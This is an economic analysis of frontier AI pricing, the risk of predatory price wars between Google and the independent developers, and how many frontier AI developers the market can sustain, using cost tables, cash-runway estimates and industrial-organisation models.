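Chinese developers have similar backers. Alibaba funds its Qwen models with money from online shopping and cloud computing. Tencent funds its own models from games and advertising, and ByteDance does so from TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose founder paid for its early work. Moonshot depends on outside investors, including Alibaba and Tencent. Z.ai and MiniMax, the smallest of the well-known developers, each raised only about $600 million when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

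The Chinese companies have been cutting prices against one another since 2024. Few American businesses buy from them directly. Roytburg reports that only 3.6 percent of the companies on Ramp's platform use Chinese or open-weight models. But the Chinese companies can still hold down American prices, since customers can use a cheaper offer to bargain without switching. After the 80 percent cut, Friar noted that Luna cost less than some Chinese open-weight models.

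### Do the prices cover the costs?

Anthropic's average price almost certainly covers the cost of serving its customers. Its computing and infrastructure expense in the third quarter was $9.863 billion, according to Sacra, which includes training and research as well as serving. Even if all of that had gone to serving, it would have come to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The comparison below uses the same method for other periods and adds all other operating costs, including stock-based pay.

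| Costs per dollar of revenue | Nearest figure for serving | All operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 48 cents, for all computing | 92 cents |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 58 cents, for all computing | $1.03 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 57 cents, for "cost of revenue" | $2.60 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | Not published | $2.35 |

If Ramp's average of 90 cents per million tokens held for all of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic would be spending at most 52 cents per million tokens on computing and 93 cents in total, or 82 cents without the donation charge. Ramp's customers are American businesses and may not be typical, so the proportions are more reliable than the amounts in cents.

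Before the prospectus, outsiders had guessed that serving cost more. Armbruster repeats an analysts' estimate that Anthropic's gross margin was roughly 40 percent, which would mean serving cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Tully reports that computing for training, research and serving combined cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, on revenue of $11.6 billion, or 48 cents per dollar. The analysts' estimate could be right for that quarter only if payments to cloud marketplaces and other costs of sale made up the difference.

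It is less clear whether Anthropic's prices cover full cost. Models no more than six months old bring in over 80 percent of its revenue (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*), so it cannot treat training as a one-off expense. But its current spending probably overstates what today's models cost to develop. Computing expense nearly tripled between the first quarter and the third, partly because of models that Anthropic had not yet started to sell. Allowing for that, its prices seem to be at or a little above full cost on average, though some subscriptions and discounted contracts may be well below it.

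OpenAI's prices are far below full cost. It spent about $2.35 for each dollar it took in during the third quarter. If its cost of revenue in 2025 is a fair guide, its average price covered the cost of serving its models that year, but the big price cuts came later.

Luna is the model most likely to be priced below its serving cost. Suppose serving it cost 57 cents per dollar of revenue at the launch price. After an 80 percent price cut, OpenAI would collect 20 cents for the same tokens. Even if the serving cost had halved, to about 28 cents, it would still exceed the price. OpenAI would break even on serving only if the cost had fallen to a fifth of the launch price or had been that low from the start. Small models can be very cheap to run, and companies often launch new ones at high margins, so the size of the cut doesn't by itself show that Luna is priced below its serving cost.

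Only the companies could settle most of these questions. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic does not publish how many tokens it sells, what it earns or spends on each, how much it pays each cloud company, or how much of its contracted computing it uses, whereas American oil companies must disclose their production, average price and cost per barrel. Anthropic's accounts will also become harder to compare over time. As it leases more equipment directly, it will spread the cost over several years, so its reported costs may rise more slowly than its payments.

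Even specialists have trouble forecasting Anthropic's profit. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis, which builds its forecasts product by product, expected a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, or an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, so the forecast was too high or too low depending on the definition of profit.

Google discloses less about Gemini than Anthropic does about Claude. Alphabet's accounts divide Gemini's costs among its consumer services, cloud business and central research budget, and give no separate profit or loss for Gemini. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google makes money on the $4.99 plan or, if it doesn't, which of its businesses covers the loss.

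## Could a price war drive out the independent developers?

In June 2026, Bill Maris, the founder of Google's venture-capital arm, asked on the *All-In* podcast what OpenAI and Anthropic would do if Google cut its token prices by 80 percent.

OpenAI has since made a cut of nearly that size itself, according to the price list in Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. By the end of September, its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $2 and $10. The charge for re-reading stored text, which according to Woolf makes up most of a coding agent's bill, fell from 50 cents to 10 cents per million tokens. Anthropic also cut its prices in September with Opus 5.5, which costs 40 to 60 percent less to use than Opus 5. Both companies are still at the frontier, but the deepest cuts came too late in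 September to show up in their third-quarter results.

### What an 80 percent cut would cost each side

Suppose Google makes the cut, both independents match it, and subscription prices and the number of tokens each company sells stay the same. Anthropic earns about $4.5 billion a month from usage charges at its third-quarter rate. JRJ reports that business customers provide about half of OpenAI's revenue, or $1.7 billion a month, and the calculation counts all of that as token sales.

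Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September. Its November listing raised another $79 billion, based on the share count in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. The total is about $250 billion. OpenAI does not publish its cash balance. If investors have paid in full, it would have about $88 billion left from its $122 billion March funding round after nine months of spending at this year's rate.

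| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly token revenue at old prices | $4.5bn | $1.7bn |
| Monthly revenue lost by matching the cut | $3.6bn | $1.3bn |
| Monthly cash result before the cut | about +$0.9bn | –$3.8bn |
| Monthly cash result after the cut | –$2.7bn | –$5.1bn |
| Money available | $250bn | $88bn |
| Time until it runs out | over 7 years | 17 months |

Anthropic would lose more revenue in a price war, but OpenAI would run out of money much sooner. Without a price war, OpenAI's money would last about two years. With one, it would have to raise more within about five months to keep enough in reserve to cover a year's losses.

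The figure for Anthropic is too optimistic, because its computing bills are about to rise steeply. If it paid them as they came due and its sales didn't grow, its money would last about three years with the price war and nearly five without it. OpenAI's bills will rise too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030, or around $15 billion a month.

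Alphabet does not publish Gemini's token sales, so this example assumes $2 billion a month. The cut would then cost Google $1.6 billion a month, about 15 percent of Alphabet's average monthly operating profit in 2025. The two independents would together lose three times as much. Google is the smaller seller on these figures, so McGee's argument that the larger seller loses more in a price war applies to the independents.

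Outlasting OpenAI would cost Google $27 billion over 17 months, or $29 billion with interest at 10 percent. To earn that back over the following five years, Google would need about $7.3 billion a year in extra profit. If OpenAI left and its token customers divided between Google and Anthropic in proportion to their present sales, Google would gain $4.3 billion a year, assuming that tokens now selling for a dollar cost 30 cents to serve. To make the other $3 billion a year, it would have to charge about 10 percent more than today's prices for five years. That would be difficult in a market where the average price businesses pay fell 41 percent in six months.

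Outlasting Anthropic as well would take Google about three years and cost around $62 billion with interest. But Google would have much more business to win, and could recover its money over five years by taking less than a third of the two companies' token business at today's prices. So the plan might pay off if both independents left, but would be a poor bet if one survived.

The 30 cents is a guess. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion, or only about 15 cents per dollar. The split is uncertain, because they also report $9.7 billion for research computing, and the two figures add up to more than the roughly $9 billion that Anthropic's quarterly figures imply for all its computing. If 15 cents is right, a price of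 20 cents would still cover the cost of serving, and an American court would probably find it lawful. Anthropic could keep serving customers at that price, but it would struggle to pay for the research that keeps it at the frontier.

### Would investors stop paying?

The financial theory of predation requires a victim that depends on outside money, and OpenAI clearly does. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a public listing until 2027. By December it had lowered its fundraising target to $20 billion, according to Radar Digital, a small outlet. That would cover about five months of its current losses.

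Anthropic has done what Telser recommended and raised its reserve before any price war. But Ortutay expects it to need more money before long, and notes that borrowing has become more expensive and that several technology companies have recently abandoned plans to go public. A price war would be more dangerous when the whole market is weak than during a boom.

Investors must also judge a developer by results that a rival can spoil. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz blamed disappointing models, its data-retention rules and a strong new OpenAI model, and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If a specialist finds several causes for one slow quarter, an investor could easily blame a weak product for a slowdown caused by a rival's discounts. Everyone would notice an 80 percent cut to a published price, but private discounts to the developer's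 best customers would be harder to spot.

Fixed bills deepen losses when revenue falls. Herrera and Kahn count at least $475 billion of cloud purchases that Anthropic has committed to, while customers had promised it only about $10.8 billion of future business as of June. Most customers can cut their use with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts for multi-year contracts, which would protect some of its revenue in a price war.

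A predator also has to know that its target is vulnerable. Anthropic's prospectus discloses most of what a rival would want to know. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can see more because Anthropic sells through their marketplaces, which Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus as saying gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

### Chips, quality and switching

Google could certainly afford $1.6 billion a month, but it may not have enough chips to serve the customers the low price would attract. If the independents refused to match the price and half their token customers moved, Google would have to serve about two and a half times as many tokens as before, and it already rents computing power from SpaceX. Using chips for 20-cent tokens would also mean not renting them to cloud customers at full price, which would give Alphabet's managers a reason to stop. If Google instead rationed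 the cheap tokens, rivals would have to match the price only for the customers Google could serve.

Low prices have not won Google the business market so far. Before the summer's cuts, the investor Tomasz Tunguz compared the prices of the leading models:

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 |
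| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |

Google was charging less than half as much as Anthropic, yet in April Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Buyers were evidently willing to pay more for a model they thought was better, but they may be less willing now that their bills are larger. One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

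Woolf points out that programmers can often try another model by changing one setting. A developer that cut prices to drive out rivals would therefore win customers quickly, but could lose them just as quickly when it raised prices again. Large corporate customers switch less easily. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that a lead on performance tests has a half-life of six to 12 months, while the cost of removing a coding tool from a company's systems lasts longer.

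A price-cutter gains most from customers who are easy to win and likely to stay, such as start-ups choosing their first supplier. Ifeng's *American AI Giants Wage Price War for Customers* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Google's cloud business was offering some start-ups up to $500,000 in credits. Some had collected more than $3 million in credits and discounts from several companies, as much as a typical American start-up raises in its first big funding round. OpenAI and Anthropic were making offers too, so the discounts weren't coming only from the rich companies.

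The rich companies would also have to share the rewards of a price war. If Google paid for one that drove out OpenAI, some of OpenAI's customers could go to Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX without those companies spending anything on it, so each rich company would prefer that another start the price war.

### Google and Amazon own part of the target

When Anthropic listed, Google held 13.4 percent of it, worth $147 billion at the offer price, and Amazon held 14.6 percent, worth $161 billion. Amazon could raise its share to 23.6 percent by converting all the notes it holds. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Google about $15 billion on paper, the same as nine months of the price cut. Alphabet has already reported a $117 billion gain on its private stake, so shareholders would see the fall in its profits.

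Google would also put a customer at risk. Anthropic has promised to pay Google $121 billion by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power, and it could not keep that promise if it were bankrupt. The payments average $1.4 billion a month, almost as much as the price cut would cost.

These ties make a price war meant to drive a rival out of business unattractive, but they do much less to prevent a milder one. Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, so it would bear about $0.5 billion of Anthropic's $3.6 billion monthly loss. That would raise Google's cost for the price cut from $1.6 billion a month to about $2.1 billion. Google's shares carry no vote, so it cannot simply tell Anthropic to raise its prices.

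Google could also target OpenAI with a cheaper chatbot plan. This would hurt OpenAI proportionately more than Anthropic, because consumers provide half of OpenAI's revenue, while subscriptions of all kinds provide only a fifth of Anthropic's. Google cut the price of its cheapest AI plan in June. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reports that OpenAI was considering its own price cuts that week and that Meta had just launched its first paid AI plans.

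Cloud marketplaces handled 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that the fees Anthropic pays for these sales rose by $2.7 billion in the same period, which suggests that the cloud companies keep at least a third of the revenue. If the fees are a fixed share of sales, an 80 percent price cut would shift about $0.7 billion of Anthropic's monthly loss to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

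Google, a part-owner of Anthropic, may have one reason to welcome bad results there, because it owes the rest of its pledge only if Anthropic meets its milestones. In Bolton and Scharfstein's model, a competitor hurts the victim's results and a separate investor withdraws. Google is both competitor and investor, so cutting its prices could free it from paying the rest. This seems a weak motive for a price war, since Anthropic now has other money and Google's existing stake is worth far more than the unpaid part of the pledge.

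If the independent developers collapsed, their suppliers would suffer too. Xu's *Subsidies, Token Billing, Price Cuts*, a Chinese article that cites The Information, says that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than half of about $2 trillion in future cloud contracts at Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says that Nvidia is in effect guaranteeing large debts for OpenAI. Such suppliers might delay bills, lend money or buy shares to keep a customer in business. The independents can therefore draw on other companies' money, though the terms would probably leave them less independent.

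Meta has the fewest reasons to avoid a price war. It has no known stake in either independent developer and no large cloud business that serves them. Its advertising profits could also pay for a long price war.

### Open-weight models limit what the winner can charge

Even if Google drove out the independent developers, open-weight models would limit what it could charge. Anyone with suitable chips can serve an open-weight model, so competition among hosting companies keeps its price close to the cost of serving it. Customers will pay more for a better model, but only as much more as the improvement is worth to them.

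Suppose a business has a task that takes a million tokens, and each time the model gets it wrong, someone spends $20 worth of time fixing the result. An open-weight model costs $1 and fails 25 percent of the time. The best closed model fails 10 percent of the time, which saves an average of $3 in repairs per task, so the business will pay up to $4 for it. If the open-weight model improves until it fails only 15 percent of the time, that limit drops to $2. But if a mistake costs $200 to fix, the limit at the original failure rates is $31. Open-weight models therefore hold down prices far more for routine work than for difficult or risky work, where a developer that survived a price war could still recoup a great deal.

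Their influence already shows in the prices of the cheapest models. DeepSeek released its V4 Flash model in April at 14 cents per million tokens read and 28 cents per million written. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, from $1 and $6 to 20 cents and $1.20. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

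The limit is looser for large companies. PitchBook argues that open-weight models lack the integration and support that keep big customers loyal, and few American businesses use them directly. Developers might also stop releasing them. Moonshot, like OpenAI, depends on outside investors, and a long price war would hurt its revenue too. People could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those models would soon become outdated.

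Some companies would have good reason to fund new developers, however. Morningstar reports that Nvidia is developing open models that would compete with Anthropic's. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it gains when models are cheap and people use more of them. A company that cut prices to drive out rivals, hoping to raise them later, would have to contend with a chip maker that benefits from low prices.

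### Other reasons for the same prices

The table sets out four innocent motives for very low AI prices and the evidence that would help to tell them from predation.

| Motive | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Data from cheap plans measurably improves later models | Contracts forbid the company to use the data |
| Selling other products | Users of cheap AI buy enough storage, advertising or software to cover the loss | The plan makes money only in forecasts where a rival leaves |
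| Filling spare capacity | Prices fall at quiet times or when a new data centre opens | The company turns away full-price customers to serve cheap ones |
| Falling costs | Serving costs fall along with prices, and prices stay low | Prices fall below serving cost, mainly for a rival's customers |

Falling costs explain at least part of the 2026 price cuts. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. According to The Information, OpenAI had halved its serving costs by the end of June, shortly before its big price cuts.

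A company that makes its own chips can also charge less without any subsidy. Anthropic pays a cloud company's profit margin and then adds its own, while Google needs only one margin (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026, *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*). If computing costs $1 and each seller adds 50 percent, Anthropic would charge $2.25 and Google would charge $1.50.

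The timing of OpenAI's planned price cuts is weaker evidence of predatory pricing than it looks. Xu reports that OpenAI was planning price cuts in June to win business customers from Anthropic, while both companies were preparing to go public. A company trying to drive out a rival would want to hurt its results at that point. But OpenAI also expected Anthropic to cut prices and wanted to move first, and it needed strong sales figures for its own listing.

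The most useful evidence would be internal forecasts showing whether a price cut would be profitable even if every rival stayed in the market. Investigators can demand such documents, but outsiders almost never see them.

### Other ways to use a long purse

A rich company can weaken a rival without cutting prices. It can outbid the rival for chips or keep more of its computing capacity for itself. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may favour their own needs or those of competitors they have invested in. Independent developers can also limit their rivals' access to supplies. One of OpenAI's suppliers disclosed in the risk factors for its share sale that its contract with OpenAI restricts it from selling certain products to some named competitors of OpenAI.

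A rival may find it easier to take a developer's staff than its chips. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta argue that a fairly small number of researchers hold much of a frontier developer's knowledge and can leave at any time. In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million to license the technology of Inflection, an independent developer, and hired most of its staff. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. Inflection stopped competing to build the most capable models, without a price war or a formal acquisition.

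The same mobility helps new competitors appear. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and caught up with OpenAI within a few years. A company that spent billions ruining a rival might end up competing with the rival's former staff, especially if investors still thought the field was promising.

Bundling may be the most effective way for a rich company to use its money. Google has built Gemini into its search engine, Android phones, Chrome browser and office software, and Microsoft has done much the same with Copilot. Both companies gain by keeping people in those products, so neither has to raise the price of AI later, and open-weight models do little to limit the gain. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta doubt that defaults will lock people in, because anyone can open a rival's chatbot in a browser. They cite a finding that one in five AI users already uses more than one app, though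 the other four may be content with the one that came with their phone.

A deep-pocketed company could realistically buy only its smaller weakened rivals outright. SpaceX bought Cursor, but hardly any company could buy Anthropic at $1.5 trillion or OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and competition authorities would examine either deal closely. Even if a price war halved those valuations, a licensing deal or a larger minority stake would be easier than an acquisition.

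### Which developers are most exposed?

Small independents are the most exposed, because they have neither large reserves nor suppliers that depend on their survival. Moonshot's backers Alibaba and Tencent build competing models. Z.ai and MiniMax each raised less in their January share sales than OpenAI now loses in a week, though they also spend far less than OpenAI.

Of the largest developers, OpenAI is in the most danger. It loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in, and it must raise more money before it can make a profit. If that became difficult, it would probably cut research, accept a lower valuation or rely more on Microsoft before it shut down, and any of these could cause it to fall behind the frontier. Anthropic would lose more revenue than OpenAI in a token price war, but it has enough money to last several years, and two of its richest rivals would lose billions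 if it failed. It is most vulnerable because of its computing contracts, which it signed expecting much higher sales.

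## How many frontier developers are likely to remain?

Six companies clearly had a frontier model in early December 2026, and four others were close. A company counts if it has a public model at least as good as the best one on sale six months earlier. That threshold is just below Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out on 9 June.

| Developer | Evidence | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 leads the main public rankings | Yes |
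| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra is first or second, depending on the test | Yes |
| Google | Third in October, ahead of Moonshot | Yes |
| Meta | By September, had passed OpenAI's best July model | Yes |
| Moonshot | 93 days behind the leader | Yes |
| Amazon | 177 days behind the leader | Yes, by a few days |
| SpaceX | Its July model scored below the best of early June | Only with a better model |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Well behind on recent tests | Doubtful |

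The figures in days come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which looks up when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. The October ranking is from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that gives every major model the same tests.

The count is between six and ten including the Chinese developers, and would be five without them, or six if SpaceX is counted. A three-month rule would exclude Amazon by a wide margin and Moonshot by two days.

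The number of frontier developers depends as much on the choice of test as on the rule for counting them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. When Artificial Analysis moved to mostly private tests in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Moonshot might not qualify as a frontier developer if only private tests were used.

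Ordinary users see much smaller differences between developers. In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) reported ratings from a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic scored 1,503 and OpenAI, in fourth place, scored 1,481, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time.

The leaders are also further ahead than their public models indicate. Synced's Chinese article *Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curves* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic had an unreleased model much stronger than Fable 5.2.

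### Who has come and gone since 2023

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, named OpenAI as the clear leader, followed by Google and Anthropic. They also listed Inflection and Cohere among the leading start-ups. The main changes since then have been:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff |
| June 2024 | Amazon hired the founders of Adept, which had not reached the frontier |
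| July 2024 | Meta released Llama 3.1, 71 days behind the leader |
| August 2024 | Google hired the founders of Character.AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek released R1, 130 days behind the leader |
| February 2025 | xAI, founded in 2023, came close to the leaders with Grok 3 |
| February 2026 | SpaceX bought xAI |
| July 2026 | Moonshot released Kimi K3, 95 days behind the leader |
| December 2026 | Amazon released Ergo's weights, 175 days behind the leader |

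Three start-ups lost their founders or most of their staff to richer companies, but none of them had fought a price war with those companies. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and had little revenue. The sale of xAI left one fewer independent developer but did not reduce the total number of developers.

Developers also fall behind the frontier and come back. Meta fell behind in 2025 and returned in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a score above 50 in July, up from two in early June. Google was not one of the six, despite its money and chips, but by October it was third. A fall in the count over a few months is therefore weak evidence of lasting concentration.

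### Why the number might fall

Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two could. Training a model is a one-off cost and serving each user costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains users. It can also reuse its data, staff and computing power to make several models. They expect much stronger competition among less capable models.

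The legal scholar Tejas Narechania makes a similar argument and adds that a popular product collects more user data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have called for government action before one company's lead becomes too large to overcome. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) summarise this case and then dispute it.

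More revenue can pay for more developers, but market growth may not solve the problem. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier AI, close to the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. If serving them costs $40 billion, $60 billion is left for training, research and other expenses. The table shows how many equal-sized developers the $60 billion could support.

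| Yearly budget per developer, excluding serving | Market of $100bn | Market of $400bn |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 6 | 24 |
| $20bn | 3 | 12 |
| $60bn | 1 | 4 |
| $240bn | None | 1 |

If the market grows fourfold, the number of developers it can support rises from three to 12 if budgets stay at $20 billion, but remains three if budgets also grow fourfold. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized spending on everything except serving was probably more than $60 billion. Customers alone could not support six developers spending that much, so investors and richer parent companies make up the difference.

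The economist John Sutton explained why budgets might keep pace with the market. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), he compared 20 food and drink industries across six countries. In industries such as salt, where firms had little to spend money on besides a plant, larger markets could have many more firms. But in industries such as frozen food, where advertising won customers, firms in larger markets advertised more, and the market stayed concentrated. Spending on better AI models could likewise keep the AI market concentrated as it grows.

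In a simple version of Sutton's model, with identical firms and free entry, the number of firms N in a large market satisfies:

(N – 1)² / N = γ / 2

Here γ is the percentage by which a firm must raise its spending to improve quality by 1 percent. Market size does not appear because a larger market leads each firm to spend proportionately more. There is room for about three firms if doubling quality takes ten times the spending, five if it takes a hundred times, and almost seven if it takes a thousand times.

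Market concentration depends on how quickly extra spending stops paying off. Test scores are a poor guide to this, because quality in the economic model means what customers will pay for, and they will pay far more for accuracy where mistakes are expensive. As developers sell AI for more valuable work, the market may support fewer of them.

### Why followers keep up

Goldstein and Salib think that people who call frontier AI a natural monopoly overlook how cheaply a company can catch up. They say OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, while DeepSeek trained its better V3 model for a little over $5 million. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. They add that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. A follower can therefore get fairly close to the leader on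 a much smaller budget.

This argument gets the direction right but exaggerates how much a company saves by being only six months late. If costs halve every eight months, waiting six months saves about 40 percent. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, long enough for the same trend to cut a $100 million cost to about $16 million. DeepSeek did better than that, but its $5 million figure leaves out the research before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. But repeating that work would not keep a company at the frontier.

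They also suggest that spending $1 billion on training and about $5 billion on serving could bring in more than $10 billion. These figures make the fixed cost look small, but they leave out most research, and OpenAI's whole research budget in 2025 was larger than its revenue.

Their argument about user data is stronger. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. This depends more on good problems with checkable answers than on a large number of users. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A coding tool, for example, can record whether a programmer kept the model's change. If this kind of training works well, popular products will have the advantage that Narechania described.

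Goldstein and Salib also point out that customers do not all want the same model. One may be better at mathematics and another at code, and some people prefer one chatbot's manner. A business can easily pay for both, so two developers can survive even if one is better on average.

The record of open-weight models supports the case for fast-following. Epoch AI puts their average lag behind closed models since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. Its lag had grown to 93 days by December only because no better open model had come out. The lag is longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model for cybersecurity, from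 Z.ai, matches the scores that closed models reached six to seven months earlier.

Training runs are also smaller than many people assumed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Synced reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote at about the same time that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. On chips that rent for $2 an hour and perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of that size would cost about $140 million, which dozens of companies could afford.

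But few of them would know what to run. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to test ideas. A follower can skip many of those tests if it learns from published papers, open models or the leader's former employees which ideas worked. So the number of frontier developers that remain depends partly on whether the improvements stay secret.

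Some of the most useful improvements may be in training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Anyone could use that public data, but the leading developers do not publish theirs. The experiment was far smaller than a frontier training run, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

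### Would AI-led research widen the gap?

Developers now use their own models to do AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If the best models speed up research the most, the company that has them could pull further ahead.

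Suppose a follower is three months behind and improving as fast as the leader. If AI doubles the leader's speed but does not help the follower, the gap will grow to six months over the next nine months, and the follower will stop counting as a frontier developer. If AI doubles both companies' speeds, the gap will shrink to six weeks, because the follower can cover the same ground in half the time. So faster progress would concentrate the industry only if the leader kept most of the benefit.

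Followers can share in the leader's research advantage by renting its public models, although the terms of use usually forbid customers from building a competing model. They cannot rent models the leader has not released, so the leader's advantage depends partly on how long it keeps its best models to itself. Safety worries or a shortage of chips could lengthen that period.

The best outside evidence on Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is hard to use. METR, a group that evaluates AI risks, drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks that its rivals do not know everything it knows and could catch up faster if they did.

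Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says METR attributed 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the true share is less than half, because Anthropic also greatly increased the computing power it used for research. The argument uses this model:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

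If a company's AI does the work of three extra researchers for every human researcher, its research labour quadruples, but its progress only roughly doubles. If the company also doubles its research computing, progress reaches 2.9 times its original speed. Between two companies with equally good AI researchers, the one with twice the research computing would progress 37 percent faster. That would favour rich companies, even if they did not cut their prices.

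Some improvements also help much more at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times. A company that could afford only small experiments might reject the design. Davidson is writing about how fast AI could improve itself, not about competition, but the example suggests another advantage for companies with plenty of computing power.

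Overall, AI-led research makes it more likely that one or two developers will pull away from the rest, but this has not clearly happened yet. Four developers joined Anthropic and OpenAI above Artificial Analysis's 50-point line in the summer of 2026, when AI was already doing a growing share of the research at Anthropic.

### How long other industries took

The economist Steven Klepper studied shakeouts, in which an industry attracts many firms and then loses most of them. He argued that large firms gain more from an improvement because they can apply it to more sales. They therefore do more research and their costs fall, until smaller firms cannot make money at the resulting lower prices. This can happen without any firm selling at a loss.

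The number of American carmakers fell from more than 270 in 1909 to nine in 1941, and the number of tyre makers fell from about 275 in 1922 to around 50 in 1936. There are far fewer AI developers, because building a frontier model already costs far more than opening an early car workshop did. Industries with expensive products and only a handful of makers are closer comparisons.

| Industry | Change in the number of firms | Time taken | Did price wars cause the exits? |
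|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips (DRAM) | About 20 makers in the mid-1990s; three with over 90 percent of sales by 2013 | About 18 years | Partly |
| Large airliners | Four Western makers in the 1970s; two by 1997 | About 25 years | Partly; high development costs mattered more |
| Web search | About ten well-known engines in the late 1990s; two large English-language ones by 2010 | About 12 years | No; search was free |
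| Cloud computing | Three firms with just over 60 percent of sales by 2025, and many smaller ones | 19 years from Amazon's launch | Only in part |

The memory chip industry shows most clearly how low prices can remove firms. Prices fell below many makers' costs, mainly because the industry had built too many factories. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Micron, an American rival, then bought Elpida. Samsung could keep investing through the bad years partly because it had other businesses, but showing that it planned to bankrupt anyone would take much more evidence than its ability to survive.

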